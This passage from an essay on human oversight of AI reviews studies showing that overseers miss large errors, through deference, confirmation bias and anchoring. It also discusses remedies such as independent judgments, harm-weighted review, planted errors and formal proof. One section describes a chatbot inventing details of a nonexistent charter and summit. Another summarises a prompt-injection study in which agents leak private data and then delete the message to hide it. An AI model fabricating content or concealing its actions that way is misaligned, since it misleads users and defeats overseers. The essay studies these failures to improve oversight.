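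Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also requires serious errors to be hard to spot, and some aren't. For example, a hospital AI that confuses two patients' records could kill someone, but a nurse who knows nothing about the disease might notice the wrong name. So the argument is stronger for a capable AI's errors in general than for its most harmful ones.

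### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Overseers who can't judge an answer often defer to the AI, which is usually sensible. Someone who would guess right 55% of the time does better by accepting the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time. But overseers who always defer on a certain kind of question catch none of the AI's errors on those questions.

This makes it easy to misread tests of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than they are. In an early test, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

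Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Across 399 attempts at questions from a factual knowledge test, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. If cross-examination had produced most of the gain, longer conversations should have improved accuracy.

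This evidence is indirect, since people may ask more about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't cover everything Bowman and colleagues found. Their participants also beat the model on questions about long stories. They had too little time to read the stories in full, so they could rarely answer from their own knowledge. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), acknowledges that deference doesn't explain this result.

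An invented example shows why the strategy works well with a weak AI but provides little oversight of a strong one. An overseer has 1,000 questions to answer. They know the answers to 600 and accept whatever the AI suggests for the other 400. As the AI improves, it first stops making mistakes on the 600 questions the overseer can answer, and only later masters the other 400.

| AI's accuracy | Errors on the 600 known questions | Errors on the 400 unknown questions | Share of errors caught | Accuracy after review |
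|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 180 | 40% | 82% |
| 80% | 50 | 150 | 25% | 85% |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 10% | 91% |
| 99% | 0 | 10 | 0% | 99% |

With the weakest AI, the overseer and the AI together answer 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for the AI alone and 60% for the overseer alone. The overseer does this without evaluating any of the AI's reasoning. With the strongest AI, the overseer knows as much as before but catches none of the AI's errors. The final answers are still more accurate than with any weaker AI, so the overseer has no reason to change strategy. But if one of the ten remaining errors were a thousand times larger than the others, the overseer would miss it just as easily.

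The decline depends on the argument's first premise. If the AI's errors were always spread evenly over the 1,000 questions, the overseer would catch 60% of them however accurate the AI became. The share the overseer catches therefore depends on which errors remain as the AI improves, and a test that reports only the combined accuracy of the person and the AI can't show which errors those are.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

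Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then again after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's direct answer.

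Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. That number overstates how many people caught the error, because in 20 of these cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the participant succeeded for some other reason, such as picking the opposite of the answer they intended. In the remaining 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining what it told them.

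Half of the participants also read a model's arguments for both answers. They weren't detectably more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs a further test.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

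GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. This happened even in a later group who earned $15 for nearly every correct answer. One participant explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI's answer, so they could only conclude that it was correct.

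If an overseer researches an answer and finds nothing against it, that is evidence for the answer, and the evidence is stronger when the research was more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose an AI gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and research exposes 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 90 answers that survive, 75 are right, so the overseer's confidence in each of those 90 should rise from 75% to 83%. Their confidence in the 10 exposed answers should fall to zero. Across all 25 wrong answers, their average confidence should fall from 75% to 50%.

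In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. This suggests that participants found few of the errors and gave too much weight to the lack of contrary evidence. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Some of the rise may still have been reasonable if participants initially trusted the AI less than its record deserved.

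A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the 106 participants in the main experiment, and the best two outscored all of those participants. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. But if people working alone make different mistakes from the AI, combining their knowledge with its answers should have produced better results than either alone. Seeing the AI's answer first may have prevented this.

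Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, on two-choice questions, with non-experts. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, so better guidance might have helped. The results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods or easier checks. Both models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. Wrong answers to two-choice questions also don't vary in size, so the experiments measure whether people rejected errors on hard questions but don't show whether they would have rejected larger errors more often.

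### Less effort as the AI improves

Overseers who could judge an answer may stop trying when the AI is usually right. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a choice between accepting an AI's suggestion and paying a cost, *C*, to find the right answer. A right answer is worth 1 to the overseer. If they think that the AI is right with probability *P*, checking is worthwhile only when

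1 − *P* > *C*

Suppose the overseer can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong, and checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of them are. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the overseer checks everything, and every final answer is right. If a better AI is right 95% of the time, the overseer stops checking, and 5% of the final answers are wrong. The better AI therefore produces worse results, until it becomes so good that it needs no checking. This assumes that a check always finds the right answer. If checks often fail, they correct fewer errors, so less is lost when the overseer stops checking.

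In the model, every error is equally bad, but severity is easy to add. If an error would cause a loss *L*, checking is worthwhile when (1 − *P*) × *L* > *C*. With a 5% chance of error and a check that costs £10, an overseer should still check any decision where a mistake would cost more than £200. As the AI improves, a sensible overseer will therefore stop checking the least important cases first. Checking less mainly risks letting serious errors through when overseers can't tell in advance which cases could go badly wrong, or when someone else would bear the loss.

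Dell'Acqua tested the model with 181 professional recruiters, who each decided which of 44 job applicants to interview. They had to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international test of adult skills. The recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The results below cover the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period, and adjust for differences between recruiters.

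| AI's accuracy | Share of suggestions followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application and followed the AI less often than those with the 85% AI, but their decisions were not detectably more accurate. Dell'Acqua's conclusion that the weaker AI led to better results relies on a score that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, and the difference in that score was barely statistically significant.

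Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who worked with it lowered accuracy by about 11 points. He thinks they intervened too much and that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, similarly found that when AI was better than people at a task, people and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone.

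Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs differently in words as well as numbers. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these differences could have affected the recruiters. Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

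The instructions also limit what the experiment can show about large errors. Dell'Acqua told recruiters using either of these AIs that its mistakes had been on "close calls", meaning applicants near the threshold for an interview. The recruiters therefore had little reason to look for a glaring mistake, and might have stayed more alert if they had expected one.

In both Dell'Acqua's example and the experiment, overseers know how accurate the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, consider what happens when workers overestimate it. In their model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends some time, *t*, checking and repairing the result. The AI fails with probability *q*. The worker repairs a failed project with probability 1 − *e*^(−*t*), where *e* is the constant 2.718, so the project succeeds with probability

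1 − *q* × *e*^(−*t*)

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the amount of checking that would maximise the number of successes if their belief about the AI were correct. The table applies the model to a worker who has 1,000 hours and needs 9 hours to set up each project. The numbers are invented, and the worker overestimates the AI to the same degree throughout.

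| AI's true success rate | Rate the worker believes | Hours of checking per project | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 2.5 | 87 | 80 |
| 30% | 59% | 1.6 | 95 | 81 |
| 60% | 90% | 0 | 111 | 67 |
| 90% | 99.7% | 0 | 111 | 100 |

When the AI's success rate doubles from 30% to 60%, the worker stops checking, and successes fall from 81 to 67, fewer than the worker would achieve with no AI. A worker who knew the AI's success rate was only 60% would check each project for about 1.5 hours and complete 87 successfully. Qi and Wang prove that this kind of decline can happen whenever workers overestimate the AI by enough. If workers underestimate it, results still improve as the AI improves, but more slowly.

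This result is theoretical, and how often it happens in practice depends on how much workers overestimate AI. The model also assumes that an hour of checking is equally likely to repair a failure whether the AI is weak or strong. If a better AI's remaining failures are the hardest for people to repair, checking would achieve less than the model predicts, and telling workers the AI's true accuracy would solve less of the problem. Both this model and Dell'Acqua's treat every failure as equally harmful, so neither predicts whether large errors would go uncorrected more often than small ones.

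### Filling in the gaps in a fluent answer

Effort doesn't help much if a wrong answer reads like a right one. In the study that included the trip to Japan, Oliveira and colleagues had three researchers evaluate answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote which. Two other researchers evaluated the same answers, then analysed the first three's scores and comments. The three rounds had ten, seven and six prompts. Those in the last round were designed to mislead, and some were about things that didn't exist.

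One of these prompts asked about changes in a new UNESCO charter on AI education that did not exist. One chatbot correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, using other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported a problem with the list. In response to another prompt, the same chatbot described the topics and outcomes of a Brussels summit that never took place, and cited credible but unrelated sources.

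Oliveira and colleagues concluded that well-written answers make evaluators more likely to "repair and fill in the gaps". Evaluators resolved contradictions for themselves or treated speculation as reasonable extra detail. They also tended to give higher scores to long answers with many references, even when the references were poor or irrelevant. They often seemed to score separate qualities, such as correctness and relevance, based on their general impression of an answer.

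Readers make this kind of repair only in their minds. Suppose an AI's report gives a company's sales as £4 million on one page and £4 billion on another. A reader may correctly assume that the second figure is a misprint, but unless they change the report, the correction fraction is zero and the next reader may believe the wrong page. Overseers may feel less need to correct an error when they can easily guess what the AI should have written.

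The study supports this explanation but doesn't measure how common the problem is. All the participants came from one university, and they found the work overwhelming, which may have made them rely more on first impressions. Oliveira and colleagues also didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones containing the same errors. That comparison could show how much the writing style matters, and whether polished writing hides large errors as effectively as small ones.

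### Which large errors might still come to light

Some gross errors are obvious to anyone. A person who knows no medicine can see that a patient isn't 400 years old. An AI that generally knows more than its overseer may still know less about a particular family or company. The call workers at the child-welfare hotline overcame large errors in a risk score because they had information the tool lacked.

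This protection fails when a very wrong answer looks ordinary. If an AI recommends 50 milligrams of a drug and the right dose is 5, someone who doesn't know the drug would probably accept either number. It also fails when the AI leaves something out, such as a dangerous interaction with another drug.

A more ambitious hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some time, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. If most tasks were like this, people could supervise an AI that solves problems far beyond their own ability. The size of an error would hardly matter, because an exact test rejects a slightly wrong answer as reliably as a very wrong one.

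One Lojban question in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues was close to this ideal. Participants had to choose between two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral that differed by one word, so a dictionary could probably settle which was better. Looking up a word could not settle the legal questions. One participant wrongly concluded that a court would allow evidence because it met several exceptions to the hearsay rule, which limits second-hand testimony. To find the mistake, the participant would have needed to know what else the law required.

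There isn't much evidence that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. The participants who checked GPT-4's answers did no better than the ten people who had to find the answers themselves. Recchia and colleagues also cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often fail to show that a subtly wrong program is wrong, even when they can write a correct one. That finding is about AI rather than people, but it matters for proposals to have AI judges assist human overseers.

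Omissions are especially hard for an overseer to catch. An AI could recommend building a factory in a report that leaves out the risk of flooding. Following that recommendation could be disastrous, but an overseer who checked every fact in the report would find no mistake. A long-term plan is also hard to check when its success depends on a judgment that nobody can test in advance.

If an error gets past the overseer, its consequences may still reveal it, as when a newly released program crashes. This works best for errors with quick, visible and reversible effects, and badly if the harm takes years to appear or has many possible causes.

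Some decisions also prevent anyone from seeing whether they were wrong. If a bank follows an AI's advice to refuse a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The AI could wrongly reject thousands of good applicants, and the bank's records would not show the error. Qi and Wang give such incomplete feedback as one reason people may continue to misjudge an AI even after long use.

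People may notice larger errors sooner, but early discovery doesn't always limit the harm. An error that costs £1,000 a day and goes unnoticed for 30 days costs £30,000. One that costs £100,000 a day costs more than three times as much, even if someone discovers and reverses it after a single day. If an error kills a patient, discovering it can protect later patients but can't undo the death.

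## Ways to make large errors easier to catch and correct

An overseer may fail to look at the evidence that would expose an error, fail to recognise the error, or change the answer too little. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others.

### Recording a human judgment first

Overseers who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can't use the AI's answer as a starting point, and they can easily see when the two are far apart. This mainly helps them notice errors.

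In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this that they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's advice.

The researchers simulated this procedure with ten existing datasets, which covered more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Across all the data, the gain was 4.45 points.

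But the tree was worse at catching the AI's errors. It did better overall because it followed the AI more often when the AI was right, and the AI was right 77% of the time. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who had the right answer and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while the second person in the tree rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

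The tree corrects an AI's error only if both people get the case right on their own. If each has a chance *p* of doing so, the chance that both do is *p*². That is 49% when *p* is 70%, but only 16% when *p* is 40%, as it might be on a hard case.

In 100 cases, the tree would give about eight more right answers than ordinary advice where the AI was right, and about three fewer where the AI was wrong. Although it would give more right answers overall, it would do more harm than ordinary advice if letting an AI's error stand is more than about three times as harmful as wrongly overruling the AI. The tree also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

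When the AI's answer is a number rather than a yes or no, an organisation could investigate only large gaps between that answer and the overseer's own estimate. Suppose the overseer's estimates are typically off by 10 units, and the organisation investigates any gap above 30. If the overseer's errors follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to the AI's, an AI error of 5 would trigger an investigation less than 1% of the time, and an error of 50 about 98% of the time. If a less knowledgeable overseer's estimates were typically off by 50, the threshold would have to be about 150 to avoid constant false alarms, and an AI error of 50 would trigger an investigation only about 2% of the time.

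Overseers who notice a gap between their own estimate and the AI's should find out what caused it, or adjust the AI's figure only for information the AI lacked, instead of averaging the two numbers.

### Listing reasons the AI could be wrong

Asking people to argue against an AI's answer they have already seen may help them move further away from it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this technique on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought each of them a ten-year-old car, suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked for their own estimate. Half of them had to give reasons against the suggested price before giving their estimate.

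| Suggested price | Average estimate, no counterarguments | Average estimate after counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the estimates | 1,043 | 347 |

The suggested prices differed by 2,200 marks, so the share of that difference that carried over into the estimates fell from 47% to 16%. For an expert who would have valued the car correctly without a suggestion, this is like removing 84% of the error in the suggested price instead of 53%.

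The experts gave twice as many arguments against the high price as against the low one, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. A larger error may therefore give a knowledgeable overseer more to object to, although the experiment did not test several sizes of error. An overseer who knows little may find no objections.

A second study, with 31 students, suggests that counterarguments don't stop a number from influencing people. Students saw a number they believed was random, then listed arguments for a high answer, for a low answer, or no arguments. The arguments moved their estimates up or down, but the gap between students who saw a high number and those who saw a low one did not detectably change. So counterarguments seem to work by pushing estimates in the opposite direction. They could also push people away from a correct answer, as Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge.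 If an AI is usually right, it makes sense to ask for counterarguments mainly where a mistake would be serious.

### Choosing what to review by possible harm

Neither method helps with outputs that nobody reviews. When overseers can't review everything, they can review more of the outputs that would do the most harm if wrong, much as auditors use monetary-unit sampling to select larger amounts more often.

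Suppose an AI handles 10,000 requests and staff have time to review 500. A mistake would cost £50,000 on 100 of the requests and £50 on the other 9,900, and the AI gets 2% of each group wrong. Without review, its mistakes would cost £109,900 on average. If staff correct every mistake in the requests they review, reviewing 500 at random would save about £5,500. Reviewing all 100 high-stakes requests and 400 of the others would save £100,400.

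Staff can do better still if they know which outputs are most likely to be wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained a detector to find false claims that two language models had both accepted. Among the 10% of accepted claims that the detector ranked as most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. The detector did much worse on datasets it had not seen in training. It also ranked claims by how likely they were to be false, regardless of how much harm they would do. Ranking them by the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause would account for both.

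Choosing which outputs to review by their potential harm fails if the estimate of harm comes from the AI's own answer. If the AI mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the case will look harmless. Estimates based on facts the AI did not produce, such as the patient's symptoms or the size of a payment, are safer. Staff should also review a random sample of the other outputs, in case they have misjudged where harm could come from.

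### Measuring what overseers miss

An organisation can't tell whether any of these remedies works unless it knows which errors its overseers miss, but its ordinary records contain only the errors that somebody found. One solution is to plant errors.

To test how the size of an error affects whether overseers catch it, testers can start with outputs they know are right and alter some of them. If the right dose of a drug is 5 milligrams, they could change it to 6, 10, 50 or 500 and show each version to different overseers. This varies the size of the error while keeping the case the same. They should grade severity separately, by asking what would happen to the patient at each dose. They also need unaltered outputs, to see how often overseers reject correct answers, and a reliable way to withdraw the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

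For each planted error, the testers record whether the overseer opened the relevant evidence, whether they flagged the error, and what final answer they gave. This gives the detection rate, *D*, and the share of the error removed after detection, *c*, at each grade of size and severity. Then let *n* be the number of real errors expected at a given grade of severity and *h* the harm that each would do. The harm-weighted catch rate is

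(sum of *n* × *h* × *D* × *c*) ÷ (sum of *n* × *h*)

where each sum covers all the grades. The formula assumes that removing half of an error prevents half of its harm. Where that is untrue, as with an error that crosses a treatment threshold, the testers should compare the harm before and after review directly.

In the invented example below, overseers fully correct every error they catch.

| Severity | Number of errors | Harm per error | Errors caught | Harm prevented | Harm remaining |
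|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | £100 | 873 (97%) | £87,300 | £2,700 |
| Moderate | 90 | £1,000 | 75 (83%) | £75,000 | £15,000 |
| Severe | 10 | £100,000 | 2 (20%) | £200,000 | £800,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 950 (95%) | £362,300 | £817,700 |

These overseers catch 95% of the errors but prevent only 31% of the harm. If they caught 810 minor errors, 75 moderate ones and 9 severe ones instead, their catch rate would fall to 89%, but they would prevent about 89% of the harm.

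Measuring how often overseers miss severe errors takes many planted cases. If overseers catch all of 10 planted severe errors, they could still be missing as many as 26% of such errors, at the 95% confidence level. They would have to catch 60 out of 60 to bring that figure below 5%. But planting all 60 at once would make errors unusually common, and people miss fewer things when they are common, so it is better to spread them out. If ten overseers each check 200 outputs a day, and one output in 500 contains a planted severe error, the test would take 15 working days.

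Planted errors also reflect what the testers can imagine. Including real mistakes that were discovered only after review would make the test more realistic, though it would still leave out mistakes that nobody has discovered.

### Why an average catch rate hides severe errors

Severe errors can be so rare that they barely affect an average. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) measured this by asking 21 language models 10,000 factual questions and grading each answer from 0 (correct) to 4. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, citing the wrong law 3, and inventing a court case 4.

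Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If *N* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, then

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *b* × *m*

where *a* reflects how many errors there are overall and *b* how quickly they become rarer as severity rises. If *b* is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. If *b* is 0.5, it makes them only about three times rarer. For 17 of the 21 models, severe errors were more common than a simple exponential decline would predict, which is what Wang means by a heavy-tailed distribution.

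Models with similar error rates could make very different numbers of major errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.7% of the questions wrongly and Qwen3-Next-80B 59.2%, but the Llama model made about 9,750 errors of severity 3 or above per million questions, three times as many as the Qwen model's 3,250. Even for the Llama model, these were only 1.6% of all errors, so an overseer who missed all of them but caught every other error would have a catch rate of 98.4%.

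The slope *b* can be misleading. In Wang's main example, two models have the same error rate and very different slopes, but each made about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or above per million questions. Counting severe errors directly is more useful for oversight.

Severe errors also tended to be of a different kind from mild ones. Among the least severe errors that human raters examined, 71% were facts the model had recalled wrongly, and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 14% were wrongly recalled facts and 39% were fabrications. An overseer who has learned to spot wrong dates may therefore have had little practice at spotting invented court cases.

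Testers also can't reliably estimate the number of severe errors from the number of minor ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict its major errors on hard ones, but the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only 4 of the 21 models, and most were too low. However, AI judges produced the counts above, and they often rated errors as more severe than people did. The models are also much weaker than today's best ones, so we can't infer much about current systems from their error rates.

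### Using AI to help find severe errors

An AI judge can read every output, which human overseers rarely have time to do, and direct their attention to the worst ones. This helps only if the judge recognises severe errors.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tested three AI judges on records of AI agents that could use email, calendars and files. Attackers had hidden instructions in material that the agents read. The judges graded the worst result of each attack from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). Owiredu-Ashley then compared their grades with those from a fixed set of rules.

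The three judges gave the same grade as the rules in 86%, 90% and 97% of 188 cases, and their wrong grades were usually too high. But all three gave a 4 to every case that should have been a 6. In one type of chain, for example, an agent sends private information to an outsider and then deletes the sent message to hide it. The judges identified the leak but did not treat the deletion as making it worse.

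There were only three such cases, so this is weak evidence of a general problem. The judges also had instructions to score "the single worst outcome", which may have led them to ignore how the actions combined. If a company sent every case graded 4 or above to a person, that person would still have seen all three. Even so, it is worth checking a judge's accuracy at each level of severity, because even the judge with 97% agreement got all of the most severe cases wrong.

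Adding another AI judge helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate instead lowers it to 4.2%.

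Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models. Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The claims were either true or false, so the study can't show whether models are more likely to share large errors than small ones. The results suggest that an organisation choosing a second AI judge should care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

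Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both have made a mistake. But if both consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, checking for contradictions won't reveal the error. Agreement between AIs is therefore a poor reason to skip human review of a decision that could do serious harm.

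### Replacing judgment with proof

For some tasks, a computer can check an AI's work exactly. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and an AI or a person writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model then has to try again.

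This removes human judgment from the step of recognising an error, so how large or conspicuous the error is no longer matters.

Formal verification has been too expensive for most software, but Kleppmann expects AI to make it much cheaper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the AI model Claude could write proofs for a cryptography paper largely on its own. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a company that verified the parts of its blockchain software it considered riskiest, and found bugs that an AI reviewer had missed.

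A proof covers only what the specification includes. For example, a proof that a program can't crash on any input up to a set size doesn't show whether its answers are useful or what happens with larger inputs. If the specification for a shop's software requires only that no refund exceeds the price of the item, a program that never pays refunds would meet it.

People therefore still have to check that the specification matches what they want. Succinct found that for a full cryptographic protocol, this can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The company found this much easier than checking every argument by hand, especially with the Lean code next to the same statements in English. But a misunderstanding in the specification could cause a very large error, and the proof checker would not detect it.

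Most decisions that people oversee also have no complete specification. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a diagnosis correct or a prison sentence fair, so proof can replace only part of the overseer's job.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act says what overseers of high-risk AI must be able to do. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that these systems enable overseers to:

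- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. Under the amending law (Council of the European Union, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

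Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so severity matters when a company decides how much oversight a system needs. But the article doesn't mention the size of errors, set a minimum catch rate, or require anyone to measure whether overseers catch severe errors as often as minor ones.

The article comes closest to requiring independent human judgments in its rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The article doesn't say that the two people must form a view before seeing the AI's match, so the same wrong match could influence both.

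The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Mussweiler and colleagues also cite a 1996 study in which warning people about anchoring did not reduce it, even when they were told which way the number would pull their answers. The Swiss auditors who already knew about anchoring were less prone to it, but that was not an experiment on warnings. There is better evidence for asking overseers for specific counterarguments than for telling them to be careful.
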